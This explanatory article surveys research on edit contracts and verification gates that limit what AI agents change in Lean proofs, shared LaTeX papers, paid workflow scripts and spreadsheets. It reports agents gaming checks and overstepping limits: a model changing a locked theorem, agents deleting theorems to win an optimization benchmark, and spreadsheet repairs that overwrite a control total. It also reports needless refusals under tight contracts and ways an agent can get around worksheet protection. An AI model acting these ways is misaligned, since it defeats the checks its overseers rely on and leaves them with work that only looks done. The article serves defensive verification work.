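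None of this shows that the statement was right when the reviewer approved it. If it was wrong, a lock preserves the mistake. ProofPatch helps somewhat by letting a reviewer challenge a statement, for example by dropping an assumption. The tool then tries to prove the altered statement and looks for a counterexample, which is how Alice could tell that `clamp_le_hi` needed its assumption.

Che and colleagues ran such checks on 1,527 statements already labeled for whether they matched their informal versions. The checks flagged 47 statements for counterexamples or contradictory assumptions, and only two of those were labeled faithful. Even when they also counted unnecessary assumptions as a warning, the checks found only 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the unfaithful statements that the checks missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, for instance because a quantifier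 was in the wrong place. Finding those requires somebody to compare the formal statement with the informal one.

### A test on Mathlib's history

To test how well receipts track real changes, Che and colleagues took 229 pairs of consecutive versions of Mathlib files. The files had no recorded reviews, so the researchers gave every theorem in the earlier versions a synthetic receipt, 12,898 in total. They compared the gate with methods that look only at text. In the table, a return is needless if neither the elaborated statement nor anything it depends on had changed beyond definitional equality. A receipt is missed if the method kept it despite such a change.

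| Method | Sent back | Needless | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the statement's text | 94 | 54 | 78 |
| Compare the whole file | 12,898 | 12,780 | 0 |
| Compare the text of the statement and of everything it names | 308 | 237 | 47 |
| The same, plus surrounding commands | 1,831 | 1,714 | 1 |
| The same, plus surrounding commands, using the kernel's list of dependencies | 1,612 | 1,495 | 1 |
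| Gate without closure fingerprints | 62 | 0 | 56 |
| Gate with closure fingerprints | 118 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing statement text misses 78 of the 118 receipts that the gate sends back, and more than half of the receipts it does send back did not need to go back. Following the names in a statement helps only partly, because a change can come from something that isn't named in the text, as with `open scoped`. The two text methods that miss only one receipt send back over 13 times as many receipts as the gate does.

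The gate scored perfectly because the researchers used its own criterion for a change as the standard. The table therefore shows how badly comparing text approximates that criterion, but not whether a reviewer would want to see all 118 theorems again. A reviewer probably wouldn't want to see some of them, such as the 26 affected by the `open scoped` change, which state the same facts as before. Mathematicians can prove that the old and new definitions are equal, but the kernel can't confirm it just by unfolding and computing. Still, 118 is under 1% of the receipts, so a few unnecessary reviews add little work.

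Elaborated terms can also differ in many irrelevant ways. In an early version of ProofPatch, two commits that only removed an import caused 110 lock violations and invalidated 88 receipts. The researchers had to change the tool to ignore several such differences.

A more serious limit is that the test considered changes to one file at a time. Editing a project file changes the environment of every file that imports it. Every lock in those files then fails and every receipt goes back, even if the edit doesn't affect the locked theorem. Upgrading Mathlib has the same effect. In these cases the gate is as coarse as comparing whole files.

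### What agents did with locked statements

Che and colleagues also tested the gate with an agent, in 344 runs with a single open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B. In 144 of the runs, the model had to supply a proof that the researchers had replaced with the placeholder `sorry`. It tried each of the 72 tasks twice, once with a single attempt and once with up to three rounds of feedback from the gate. With feedback, it repaired 37 of 41 proofs in small example files, but only 7 of 31 in Mathlib.

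The other 200 runs tested whether the model would respect a lock. The researchers altered a theorem's statement, for example by dropping an assumption or changing ≤ to <, which usually made it false. They then locked the altered statement and asked the model to prove it. They ran each of these 50 tasks with and without feedback, under both a default prompt and one that forbade giving up.

| Outcome | Default prompt | Prompt that forbade giving up |
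|---|---|---|
| Model declined and returned the file unchanged | 78 | 25 |
| File did not compile | 6 | 55 |
| Gate accepted a proof of the altered statement | 11 | 12 |
| Gate refused a forbidden file | 5 | 8 |
| Total runs | 100 | 100 |

The accepted proofs were legitimate, because some of the altered statements were still true. The gate rejected all 13 files that changed a locked statement or left a `sorry`. Five of those files came from the default prompt, and of these, four had left the `sorry` and one had changed the statement.

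In that one run, the model put back the assumption the researchers had removed. This made the theorem true again and was arguably the best mathematical repair, but the model had no authority to make it. When the model refused instead, it left the locked statement as it was. That is a safe failure, and a person could then decide whether the statement was wrong. The second prompt made refusals much rarer. Broken files replaced most of the lost refusals, and forbidden files increased only slightly.

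Thirteen forbidden files from one model are a weak test of the gate, especially against an agent that deliberately tries to get around it. We also can't infer from them how often stronger models overstep.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on a larger scale. Their benchmark, OPAL-Bench, asks agents to improve whole Lean projects on measures such as code length, which an agent can easily reduce by deleting theorems. The contract protects the statements that the project's written plan names as its goals, between 5% and 19% of all declarations, along with the definitions those statements refer to. Agents can rework the remaining declarations but generally can't delete them. When the agents knew nothing of the contract, 48% of the runs accepted as improvements failed a later check of whether the mathematics had survived. Telling the agents its rules without enforcing them reduced this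 to 7%, but Liu and colleagues note that the remaining bad results looked genuine and that only an outside check could identify them.

### Putting the old statement back

The gate rejects a patch that breaks a lock, even if the patch also contains a useful proof. *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes a system that tries to save the proof. The system uses language-model agents to write Lean versions of published optimization algorithms and prove that they converge. While an agent works on a proof, the system protects the *signatures* of the declarations that correspond to the published work. A theorem's signature is its name, assumptions and conclusion. If the agent changes a protected signature, the system restores the old one and keeps the new proof. If the agent deletes the declaration, the system reverts the whole file.

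Lean then checks the saved proof against the original statement. A proof that doesn't depend on the change still passes. If the agent had added the conclusion as an assumption, as in the Isabelle case, the proof would fail instead of being wrongly accepted.

*FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean on the theory of finite groups. The system records a hash of every existing declaration before an agent starts. When the agent stops, the system compares the hashes. If any differ, it rejects the work and tells the agent which declarations to restore. Nie and colleagues don't rely on a prompt to protect the statements, because a model may change one by accident. They don't rely on the source text either, because a Lean file can contain programs that create or alter declarations as it compiles.

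ProofLoom's automatic check can miss changes to the body of a definition. The first line of `clamp`, its signature, is identical before and after the patch, so a signature check would let the new body through. ProofLoom leaves definition bodies to language models. One of them, Audit, examines definitions during proof work. If a definition has to change before a proof can succeed, another agent drafts the revision and records what changes and which passage of the publication supports it. A model called Judge then decides whether to approve the revision. Such revisions resemble the wider contracts that Woodcock and colleagues used for the water tanks, except that a person approved those.

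Wang and colleagues tested Judge on 43 points where earlier work had become stuck. The system proposed one incorrect repair with Judge and six without it. In one of the six, the agents strengthened a definition by adding a condition that the published theorem does not state, so the theorem covered fewer cases than the original. These counts are small, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated errors by the models could still move a theorem away from its source.

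### Checking a finished proof against a trusted statement

Often the only question is whether an agent proved the theorem it was given or a different one, and nobody needs to track a whole history of edits. The organization that develops Lean maintains a tool called Comparator to check this. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it for any proof that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

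The person who sets the task writes a challenge file with the theorem and a `sorry` in place of the proof. The agent submits a solution file. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, *Comparator* builds both files in a sandbox and checks that every declaration used in the theorem's statement is the same in both. It then checks the axioms and runs the solution through the kernel again. If the challenge contained the old `clamp`, a solution with the new one would fail, even if the theorem's text matched.

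*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Comparator to grade AI attempts at 68 open mathematical conjectures. The agent works in one isolated container, and Comparator runs in another with its own clean copy of Lean. Only the agent's submitted source code passes between them, so the agent can tamper with its own copy of the conjecture or of Mathlib without affecting the verdict.

Comparator also greatly reduces how much a person has to read. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) collects the main theorems and the definitions they need in a single 170-line file, less than a hundredth of the project. A reader who knows Mathlib can check those lines and leave the rest to Comparator and the kernel. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the corresponding file has 30 lines. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (Pegden, 2026) applies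 the same idea while agents are still working. In a project with 156 definitions and theorems, the meaning of the five main results depended on only four definitions. A person approves these nine items, and any later change to one of them requires new approval.

An older tool, SafeVerify, compares two compiled Lean files in a similar way. It requires each theorem to have the same statement in both and each finished definition to have the same body. But according to Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page, if the trusted file leaves a function f for the agent to write, and a finished function g calls f, the agent may change the body of g as well.

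An agent can fail a comparison without overstepping. In *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, Patel (2025) reported running SafeVerify on proofs by several agents. Of 234 proofs by Claude Opus 4.5 that compiled, 203 passed. Most of the failures across the agents came from `native_decide`, a command that uses compiled code for a calculation instead of the kernel, and not from altered statements. Strict comparisons can also raise false alarms. In a discussion that Rute (2025) began with *Does anyone use Comparator?*, a developer of the Seed-Prover system described rejections caused by the team's adding `open Classical` above a theorem. The team had to inspect those cases by hand.

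Comparator gives much weaker protection if the task leaves a definition for the agent to fill in. Reservoir's example is a challenge to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The agent has to define an answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the agent can define it as the Riemann hypothesis itself and then prove the equivalence in one step. The kernel accepts the proof, and the definition has the required name and type. Comparator's developers therefore require a further check of every such solution, by a person if necessary.

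## Document editing with other authors: permission tied to one version

The Isabelle and Lean checks compare an agent's work with a stored original that nobody else is editing. In a shared document, other people keep writing while the agent works. *REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to change the title of a paper. After the agent reads the file, a co-author revises one of its sections. The agent then changes the title in the copy it read earlier and writes that whole copy back, which erases the co-author's revision.

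This is a *lost update*, and the usual checks can miss it. The paper compiles and has the right title, so it passes the validator. It may also pass a conformance check, because the title is the only difference between the new file and the copy the agent read. The agent kept to its task but worked on an outdated version, so the check has to use the document as it stands when the agent writes its change.

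### Refusing a write to an outdated version

The standard remedy is to number the versions. A program must submit the number of the version it read along with its edit, and the system rejects the edit if a newer version exists. This is called optimistic concurrency control and dates to at least 1981. It suits documents in which edits rarely collide, because nobody has to lock the file in advance.

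Google Docs offers this technique to outside programs as an option. According to Google's developer guidance, a program can send a version identifier with its edit, and the edit fails with an error if anyone has changed the document since that version. If the program sends no identifier, Google applies the edit to the latest version.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, which applies the same rule to teams of agents working on shared files. When STORM refuses a write, it sends the agent the current text, the changes since the agent last read the file, and a list of other files that have changed since the agent read them. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, because two agents could otherwise keep invalidating each other's edits.

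A version check stops an agent from overwriting a co-author's revision with an old copy, but an agent that has just read the latest version can still pass the check and delete the revised section. Chen and colleagues' system, RevGuard, therefore combines the version check with an edit contract.

### What the contract contains

RevGuard works on projects written in LaTeX, a system in which authors type plain text with formatting commands and a program compiles it into a PDF. Each contract has six parts:

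C = (v, R, W, A, B, P)

The contract applies to version v. R and W are the sets of files that the edit reads and writes, and A is the set of files that may change. B is the maximum number of lines that may change, and P lists the exact text fragments that must remain, each in a particular file.

In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to change a paper's title from "A Baseline Paper" to "A Transaction-Safe Paper" and leave the author and the body alone. Apart from the read set, the contract is:

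```
version (v):              the version the agent read
files to change (W, A):   main.tex
line budget (B):          at most 2 changed lines
must survive (P):         \author{Ada Researcher}
                          \label{sec:introduction}
                          \label{sec:method}
```

The budget is presumably two lines because a list of differences counts a replaced line twice, once for the old text and once for the new.

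This contract is looser than the Isabelle one, which required every byte outside a marked region to stay the same. The agent may change any line of `main.tex` as long as it stays within the budget and the three fragments remain. It could leave the title alone and alter a figure in the results instead. The contract limits the size of such a mistake but does not prevent it.

An agent made a similar mistake in a later test. It had to change the section heading "What is Deep Learning?" but instead changed a comment earlier in the file that contained the same words. RevGuard accepted the edit because it was small and left the protected text intact. Only a separate check of the heading showed that the agent had not done the task.

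### Stage, preview and commit

RevGuard treats an edit like a database transaction, a group of changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all. After RevGuard installs the contract, the agent *stages* its edit by writing it to a holding area, which leaves the shared document unchanged. RevGuard then runs a *preview* to check that the staged edit changes only allowed files, stays within the line budget and keeps every protected fragment. If the edit passes, the agent can *commit* it to the shared document. If it fails, the agent can correct the edit and preview it again, or roll it back.

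When a preview passes, RevGuard computes an identifier from the base version, the contract and the staged text. The commit must include the same identifier, and it fails if the shared document has changed since the preview. Without this rule, the commit could apply a different edit from the one that passed, because the staged text or the document might change between the two steps. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem.

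In the lost-update example, the co-author's revision creates a new version of the paper, so the agent's commit fails. The agent has to read the revised paper and stage the title change again on that version. It also can't loosen the contract once it has staged any text.

### Turning an instruction into a contract

Someone still has to write the contract, but a person who wants a new title is unlikely to list the section labels that must be kept. Many requests have no stated scope.

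RevGuard has a language model draft the contract from the instruction and a limited view of the project. A second model, with its own prompt, reviews the draft and proposes a revision. Fixed code then combines the two versions and installs the result. The code makes the lists of files consistent, removes protections for files that nobody may change anyway, and calculates the line budget when the instruction gives an exact replacement. For files that may change, it keeps the first model's protections even if the second model drops them, unless a protection would block the requested replacement.

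The code also checks that every protected fragment occurs in the document, because a contract can't preserve text that isn't there. Chen and colleagues treat both models and the editing agent as unreliable, and trust only the software that stores the versions and applies the rules.

These rules match text literally, which caused failures in one task. The task was to replace the title "Dummy title", and the source line was `\title{Dummy title} %TODO Please add`. The drafting model protected the whole line, including the comment at the end. The fixed code should have removed this protection, because it covered the text that the agent had to replace, but the code matched only the title command alone, not the longer fragment. In one run, the agent refused to make the edit. In another, it kept the old title in a comment, and the task's final check rejected the result. Both runs used contracts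 that the second model had not reviewed, and the two corresponding runs with reviewed contracts succeeded.

### A test with 144 runs

Chen and colleagues tested RevGuard on 12 editing tasks from two LaTeX templates, one for conference proceedings and one for grant applications. In each task, after the agent staged its edit, the benchmark introduced a deliberate fault by altering the staged text or the shared document, for example by removing a passage that had to be kept. They mainly wanted to know whether the fault would reach the final document.

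GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each attempted every task twice under three types of contract. One was the first model's draft after automatic checks, another had also gone through the second model and the fixed code, and the third was a reference contract the researchers wrote by hand.

| Contract | Tasks completed | Faults committed |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted by a model | 46 of 48 | 0 |
| Drafted by one model, reviewed by another | 46 of 48 | 0 |
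| Written by hand | 44 of 48 | 0 |

The models put the necessary protections into the contracts without seeing the faults or the reference contracts. In all 48 runs with a reviewed contract, even the first draft protected as much as the reference contract did. This result is more useful than the finding that fixed code catches a missing fragment if the contract lists it, which is expected.

The models were less good at permitting the right edit. By the researchers' measure, 24 of the 48 draft contracts permitted the intended edit without needless restrictions. Review raised this to 31 and made no contract worse. Most runs with the 17 contracts that still fell short of the reference succeeded anyway, and the review did not lead to more completed tasks. The review cost 7 cents of the about 4 dollars spent on the 48 runs.

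Chen and colleagues suggest that the handwritten contracts did worse because a very tight contract can cause needless refusals. Their account of the four failed runs only weakly supports this. In one, the agent noticed the seeded fault and rolled back its edit, which was safe but left the task undone. In the other three, the agent mistyped a citation command or ran out of steps. A difference of two runs in 48 could also easily be chance. The "Dummy title" case is better evidence that tight contracts have a downside, although a model wrote that contract.

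### A larger test against simpler methods

The next test used 30 tasks from three other projects, added Gemini 2.5 Flash as a third editing model, and compared RevGuard with simpler ways of writing to a file. Each of the five methods had 180 of the 900 runs. One run with whole-file replacement produced no result because the model provider kept returning errors.

| Method | Tasks completed | Faults committed |
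|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Replace an exact piece of text | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Replace an exact piece of text, with the patch bound to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Contract drafted by a model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract drafted by one model, reviewed by another | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Neither contract method let a fault through, and both completed far more tasks than the other methods. Whole-file replacement also committed no faults, but it completed under 5% of its tasks, so the lack of faults is a weak reason to use it. The agent completed ten fewer tasks with the reviewed contracts than with the drafts, so there is no reason here to think the second model makes it more useful.

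Chen and colleagues had registered a stronger claim before the test, with conditions to be checked in a fixed order. One of the first conditions was that every run in the reviewed group have a complete contract. In one run, the reviewing model twice listed a fragment with extra backslashes, so it did not match anything in the document. RevGuard therefore did not install the contract or start the edit. This caused no harm, but the condition had failed, and under their own rules they had to call the result inconclusive. The figures in the table are therefore descriptive and do not confirm the registered claim.

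They then changed the reviewing model's prompt and the fixed code, and ran 96 more episodes, half with the old version and half with the new. Every run produced a valid contract, and no fault got through. But the backslash error did not occur again in either half, so only a replay of the original response shows that the new code handles it.

### What Git does and does not check

Git, a version control system widely used by programmers, can combine simultaneous edits with a *three-way merge*, which compares two edited copies of a file with the version from which both started. Git keeps both edits if they affect different lines and reports a conflict if they overlap.

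At a reviewer's request, Chen and colleagues ran the same 30 tasks with Git in place of RevGuard, again for 180 runs. The agent reached the merge in 176 runs, and Git merged all of them without a conflict. But 123 of the seeded faults ended up in the final document, and only 53 runs completed the task.

All 123 faults came from the 144 runs that tested limits such as which files the agent could change and which citations had to remain. Only 17 of those runs succeeded. In the other 36 runs, the only difficulty was another person's edit, made either elsewhere in the same file or after the agent had prepared its own change. Git handled all 36 correctly. It would also have preserved the co-author's section in the example with the title, without a contract.

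Git could not have detected these faults because it had no information about what the instruction allowed. An edit that deletes a citation merges as cleanly as one that corrects a typo. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Git as people use it, because RevGuard's preview showed the agent what was wrong and let it make a correction, whereas the Git runs allowed one merge attempt and no review. A team that reads the differences before merging would probably have caught some of the faults. A team can also use both methods, with Git to combine the edits and a contract to limit them.

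All these tests concern small edits to LaTeX files, and the main one had only 12 distinct tasks. The researchers tried to assemble a larger set but could not find enough suitable projects. They have not released their code. Most importantly, they planted the faults themselves, so the Git test, which had 123 faults, measures how often a bad change gets through once it exists, but not how often an agent would make one.

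### How much damage agents do without planted faults

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures the damage models cause when they edit documents, without planting any errors. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 types of work, from accounting to music notation. Each task consists of an edit and its reverse. In one, the model splits a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so any difference from it is damage.

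The researchers wrote a program for each type of document to compare the content and ignore harmless changes of form. In a recipe, writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't change the score, but writing 800 g lowers it sharply. A score of 100 means the document came back intact. The researchers put 19 models through ten such round trips in a row, for a total of 20 edits.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss |
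|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average. About 80% of the total damage came from large losses, meaning drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip. The documents came through most round trips almost unchanged and then lost a lot in one. This is mildly good news for conformance checks, since a check after every edit needs to catch only a few big failures to prevent most of the damage.

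The type of damage also affects which checks will catch it. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. Counting the entries in a ledger would reveal a missing payment but not an incorrect amount. RevGuard would catch both, but only in fragments that the contract lists as protected.

A line budget would not help here, because splitting a ledger legitimately changes almost everything about the file. The contract would need a rule about the content, such as requiring every payment to appear exactly once with its original date and amount.

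All four models that the researchers tested with tools for editing files and running code scored lower than they did without them, by 6 points on average, although GPT 5.4 lost only about 3. The models often rewrote files themselves even when they could have used code. Scores also fell more on longer documents. GPT 5.4 ended with 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

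Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* cautions that the benchmark is a stress test, with little human checking between steps and only a basic set of tools. Commercial products can add checks that reduce the damage. Results also depended heavily on the type of document, and Python code lost less than 1% on average. Models are also improving quickly. GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 are 16 months apart, and newer models have appeared since. The 25% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a current agent does to a paper when asked for a new title.

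*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) tests smaller edits, using a tool for repairing LaTeX manuscripts in which a model may replace at most 40 consecutive lines at a time. The tool accepts an edit only if the document compiles, every citation has an entry in the bibliography or already appeared in the manuscript, and every experimental result appears in the experiment's log. Yang planted a defect in short test articles and asked the model Qwen3.7-Plus to repair it, for 192 repairs in all. The model caused any damage other than the planted defect.

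PatchWrite accepted 144 of the edits. Each article also contained an unrelated sentence saying that an encoder had 12 layers, and 94% of the accepted edits left it intact. In the other eight or so, the model altered or removed the sentence, and the edit still passed every check. The test used one model and one such sentence in artificial articles, so it can't give a general rate, but it shows that limiting the size of an edit doesn't prevent changes to unrelated text.

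### Repairs to a workflow that has already spent money

If an agent damages a document, its authors can restore an earlier version, but they can't undo a payment that way. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (Jiang, Pan and Wu, 2026) studies scripts that a model writes to make a series of calls to outside services, some of them expensive. Suppose a script orders four images and the fourth order fails. The model repairs the script, and the system reruns it from the beginning. The first three images are already paid for, so the system should take them from its records instead of ordering them again.

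To do that, the system has to recognize the three completed calls in the rewritten script. In one real case, the model moved the image order into a separate helper function, a common programming change. The repaired script made the same calls in the same order and passed every rule of the platform's checker. But the system identifies a completed call by its place in the script, and the repair had removed that place. The system would have treated the moved call as new and paid for the images a second time.

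Jiang and colleagues prevent this with a contract that protects the code of every call that has already succeeded and lets the model rewrite everything else. The protected code grows as the script runs, so nobody has to choose it in advance. Before a repaired script starts, a gate checks that each protected call is still in its place, uses the same service and has the same code.

While the script runs, the system also compares each call's input with the recorded one and stops if they differ. This second check is needed because a call's input can change while its code stays the same, for instance if an image description comes from another part of the script. Without the check, the system could return the old image for a new description. The researchers had a model change a brand color in 20 scripts so that the call's input changed but its code didn't. The check stopped all 20, whereas a system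 that reuses results without comparing inputs returned the outdated result every time.

The gate also stops harmless reorganization, such as the move into a helper function. Recognizing calls by their input instead of their place would allow such moves, but it can confuse two calls that have the same input and different purposes. Jiang and colleagues built 15 tasks that needed two separate results from identical inputs. Matching by place passed all of them, while matching by input failed all of them because the second call received the first call's result. They also prove that a method can't both follow a call that moves and avoid such confusion if it looks only at the call and its immediate surroundings.

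The researchers tried the gate on 26 repaired scripts that each had at least two completed calls. It accepted 22 and stopped 4 because a protected call was missing from its place. The accepted scripts reused 258 earlier results, made 22 new calls and repeated none. The model had written these repairs without knowing which calls were protected.

The gate accepted more repairs when the prompt told the model which calls were protected. In a separate test with 12 repairs for each prompt, it accepted 3 final repairs when the model saw only the error message, 8 when the prompt also listed the protected calls, and 9 when the prompt explicitly banned moving them. The samples are small, but even with the ban, a quarter of the repairs would have broken the contract, so the gate was still needed.

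The gate can't determine whether a repaired script will reach a protected call. If the model shortens a loop from three rounds to one, the call is still in place, but the script skips two results that somebody has paid for. The system reports the skipped results and lets the run finish unless the operator has chosen a stricter setting. A crash is harder to handle if it happens after the system sends an order but before it records the reply, because the system can't determine whether the provider completed the work. It then stops and lets the operator decide whether to order again, which may mean paying twice.

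## Spreadsheet fixes: protecting cells, formulas and control totals

A spreadsheet cell stores either a fixed entry, such as a typed number, or a formula that calculates a value from other cells. The grid normally shows only the value, so an agent can replace a formula with a number without any visible difference. Because formulas use values from other cells, a single edit can also change figures in many cells the agent did not edit.

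Suppose a small firm lists three payments of 120, 80 and 50 in cells B2 to B4. Cell B5 should add them up, but its formula, `=SUM(B2:B3)`, leaves out the last payment and gives 200. Cell D1 holds a *control total* of 250, which the bookkeeper copied from the bank statement to check the sum. The validator tests whether B5 equals D1. The test fails, and the bookkeeper asks an agent to fix it. The edit contract lets the agent change the formula in B5 and protects everything else.

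### Four repairs that pass the check

| Repair | B5 stores | B5 shows | D1 shows | Only B5 edited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the range | `=SUM(B2:B4)` | 250 | 250 | Yes |
| Change D1 to 200 | `=SUM(B2:B3)` | 200 | 200 | No |
| Change B3 from 80 to 130 | `=SUM(B2:B3)` | 250 | 250 | No |
| Type 250 into B5 | 250 | 250 | 250 | Yes |

Changing D1 replaces the evidence, as deleting the discount test did. Changing B3 falsifies a payment, so the list now adds up to 300, and B5 shows 250 only because it still leaves out the last payment of 50. Both are false successes, and comparing the protected cells with their original values catches them.

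Typing 250 into B5 is harder to catch. The agent wrote only to the cell it was allowed to change, and the total is right today. But if the bookkeeper later changes the last payment from 50 to 60, B5 will still show 250 and match D1, so the check will pass even though the payments add up to 260.

The contract must therefore list the writable cells and also limit what kind of content each may hold. Requiring a formula in B5 rules out the typed number but not `=250`, or `=D1`, which would make the check compare the control total with itself. A stricter rule could allow only formulas that refer to B2:B4 and contain no typed numbers. Even then, `=B4+B4+B4+B4+B4` would pass, since five times 50 is 250.

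A better validator can close that gap by changing each payment in a scratch copy and checking that the total changes by the same amount. Raising B4 from 50 to 60 should raise B5 from 250 to 260. The formula that adds B4 five times would give 300, and `=D1` would stay at 250.

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites the instructions for an agent, and for the model that grades it, using the results of practice tasks. One resulting set of instructions for an Excel agent includes a rule that closely fits the bookkeeper's case. If the agent's own count disagrees with a total in the workbook, the agent should first suspect that it has the wrong range, commonly because it missed the final row, and it should never overwrite a correct total with a wrong one. This rule may steer an agent away from D1, but it can't stop an agent that ignores it.

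### Comparing formulas and reporting values

Suppose C5 holds `=B5*0.2`, a 20% tax on the total. Correcting the range raises C5 from 40 to 50, although nobody edited that cell. A conformance check that compared displayed values would reject this correct repair because a protected cell had changed. If the check instead allowed C5 to show 50, the agent could type 50 over the formula. The tax would look right but would no longer update when the total changed.

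The check should therefore compare what each cell stores. Let s(c) be the stored content of cell c before the edit and s′(c) its stored content afterwards. E is the set of editable cells, and K is the rule on what they may hold:

Conforms = (s(c) = s′(c) for every cell c outside E) AND (s′(c) satisfies K for every cell c in E)

Here E contains only B5. The correct repair passes because C5 still stores the formula `=B5*0.2`. As with shared documents, the old copy must still be the current version when the agent writes its change.

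Recalculated values belong in a separate report for a person to read:

```
Stored content changed:   B5   =SUM(B2:B3)  ->  =SUM(B2:B4)
Values changed:           B5   200          ->  250
                          C5   40           ->  50   (recalculated)
```

The new tax figure is correct, but somebody needs to know about it if the firm has already filed a return with the old one. For a similar reason, when a definition changes, ProofPatch sends the theorems that depend on it back to reviewers. Not every change in value can count as a violation, though, because a formula such as `=TODAY()` gives a new result each day without any edit.

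The report also needs up-to-date values. A workbook file usually stores each formula with its last calculated result, and a program that edits the file outside Excel can leave an old result in place. In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained and tested spreadsheet agents, recalculating each edited workbook in Excel before scoring it.

### Protected content outside the visible cells

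A program that reads the file can compare hidden rows and columns as easily as visible ones, whereas a person looking at a screenshot can't. But comparing cell contents still misses several kinds of damage.

Excel stores dates as numbers and uses a format to display them. If an agent removes the format, 7/3/2025 appears as 45841, although the stored number is the same. A validation rule limits what people can enter in a cell, for example to "Pass", "Fail" or "Held". If an agent removes the rule, existing entries don't change, but somebody can enter a wrong one later. The service that hosts a spreadsheet usually stores its sharing permissions, so comparing two downloaded copies would not reveal that an agent had made the spreadsheet public. The checker has to get the permissions from the service.

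A fuller contract for the bookkeeper's task might look like this:

```
may change:    B5, to a formula that refers only to B2:B4
               and contains no typed numbers
must stay:     stored content of all other cells, including hidden ones
               formats, validation rules and named cells
               the order and number of rows, columns and sheets
               sharing permissions
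report only:   recalculated values
```

### When rows move

Forbidding new rows keeps the check simple, but many tasks need them. Suppose an agent inserts a row above the first payment after the bookkeeper's formula has been corrected. The payments move to B3:B5, the total moves to B6, and the spreadsheet changes the total's formula to `=SUM(B3:B5)`. A comparison by cell address would report almost every cell as changed. Before comparing cells, the checker has to match the old rows to the new ones and translate the references in the old formulas.

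The spreadsheet's automatic adjustment may also differ from what the user wanted. Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kale* that Excel, Google Sheets and Apple's Numbers do not extend a range to include a row inserted directly above or below it, although Excel shows a warning. The total would then leave out a payment entered in the new row. The fault in B5 could have arisen this way, if somebody inserted the row for the last payment just below the range.

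Sorting moves data without updating references to it, so a formula meant for one customer can end up using another customer's figure. The formula's text stays the same, so a conformance check would flag the sort only because the stored contents of the sorted cells had changed.

Coblenz and colleagues tested how well people cope with these effects. They gave four tasks to 25 people, 12 using Google Sheets and 13 using Kale, a prototype spreadsheet the researchers built. Kale formulas can refer to single cells, whole rows or whole columns, but not to ranges such as B2:B4. The table shows how many people ended up with the expected kind of error, excluding those who did not reach a task or whose other mistakes kept them from encountering the problem.

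| Change to the table | Errors in Google Sheets | Errors in Kale |
|---|---|---|
| Adding classes at the start and end of a list | 7 of 12 | 0 of 13 |
| Adding a project column beside the averaged ones | 10 of 12 | 11 of 13 |
| Adding students from a new class | 5 of 10 | 0 of 13 |
| Sorting students by name | 5 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| Sorting rows that contain named cells | 7 of 9 | 0 of 13 |
| Moving rows at the edge of a range | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

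Kale gives every row a permanent identifier, so a reference to a row still points to it after it moves. A conformance check could use similar identifiers to match rows. Kale did not help with the added project column, because the formula had to average only part of each row and so listed its cells one by one. The groups also did not differ significantly in the total number of correct formulas after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

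The participants were aged 18 to 27, and the study barred them from using generative AI, so the study gives no error rate for agents. But an agent working in Google Sheets faces the same automatic adjustments, and most of these errors leave a plausible number on the screen.

### What protected ranges enforce

Excel and Google Sheets let people protect cells, which looks like a ready-made edit contract. In Excel, every cell is locked by default, but the locks take effect only when somebody protects the sheet, so the bookkeeper would unlock B5 and then protect the sheet.

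Microsoft warns in its documentation that worksheet protection is not a security feature, and an agent that can run code can get around it in several ways. A script can turn protection off if there is no password or if the agent has it. A macro can also protect a sheet so that people can't type in locked cells but macros can still change them. A Python library such as openpyxl edits the file without opening Excel, so the locks don't stop it.

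Google enforces protected ranges on its own servers, so they apply to scripts as well as to typing. A script's edit access depends on the account it runs under. The owner of a spreadsheet can always edit its protected ranges, so an agent that uses the owner's account can change D1. If the owner installed a script that starts automatically after an event, such as an edit, it runs with the owner's permissions even when somebody else makes the edit.

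It is safer to give the agent its own account and leave that account off the list of people who may edit the protected cells. The protection must also be set to block edits, because Google Sheets has another setting that only shows a warning.

Neither program's protection fully specifies what an agent may change. An agent with access to B5 can still type 250 into it. Protecting C5 prevents edits to its formula, but its value still changes from 40 to 50 when B5 changes.

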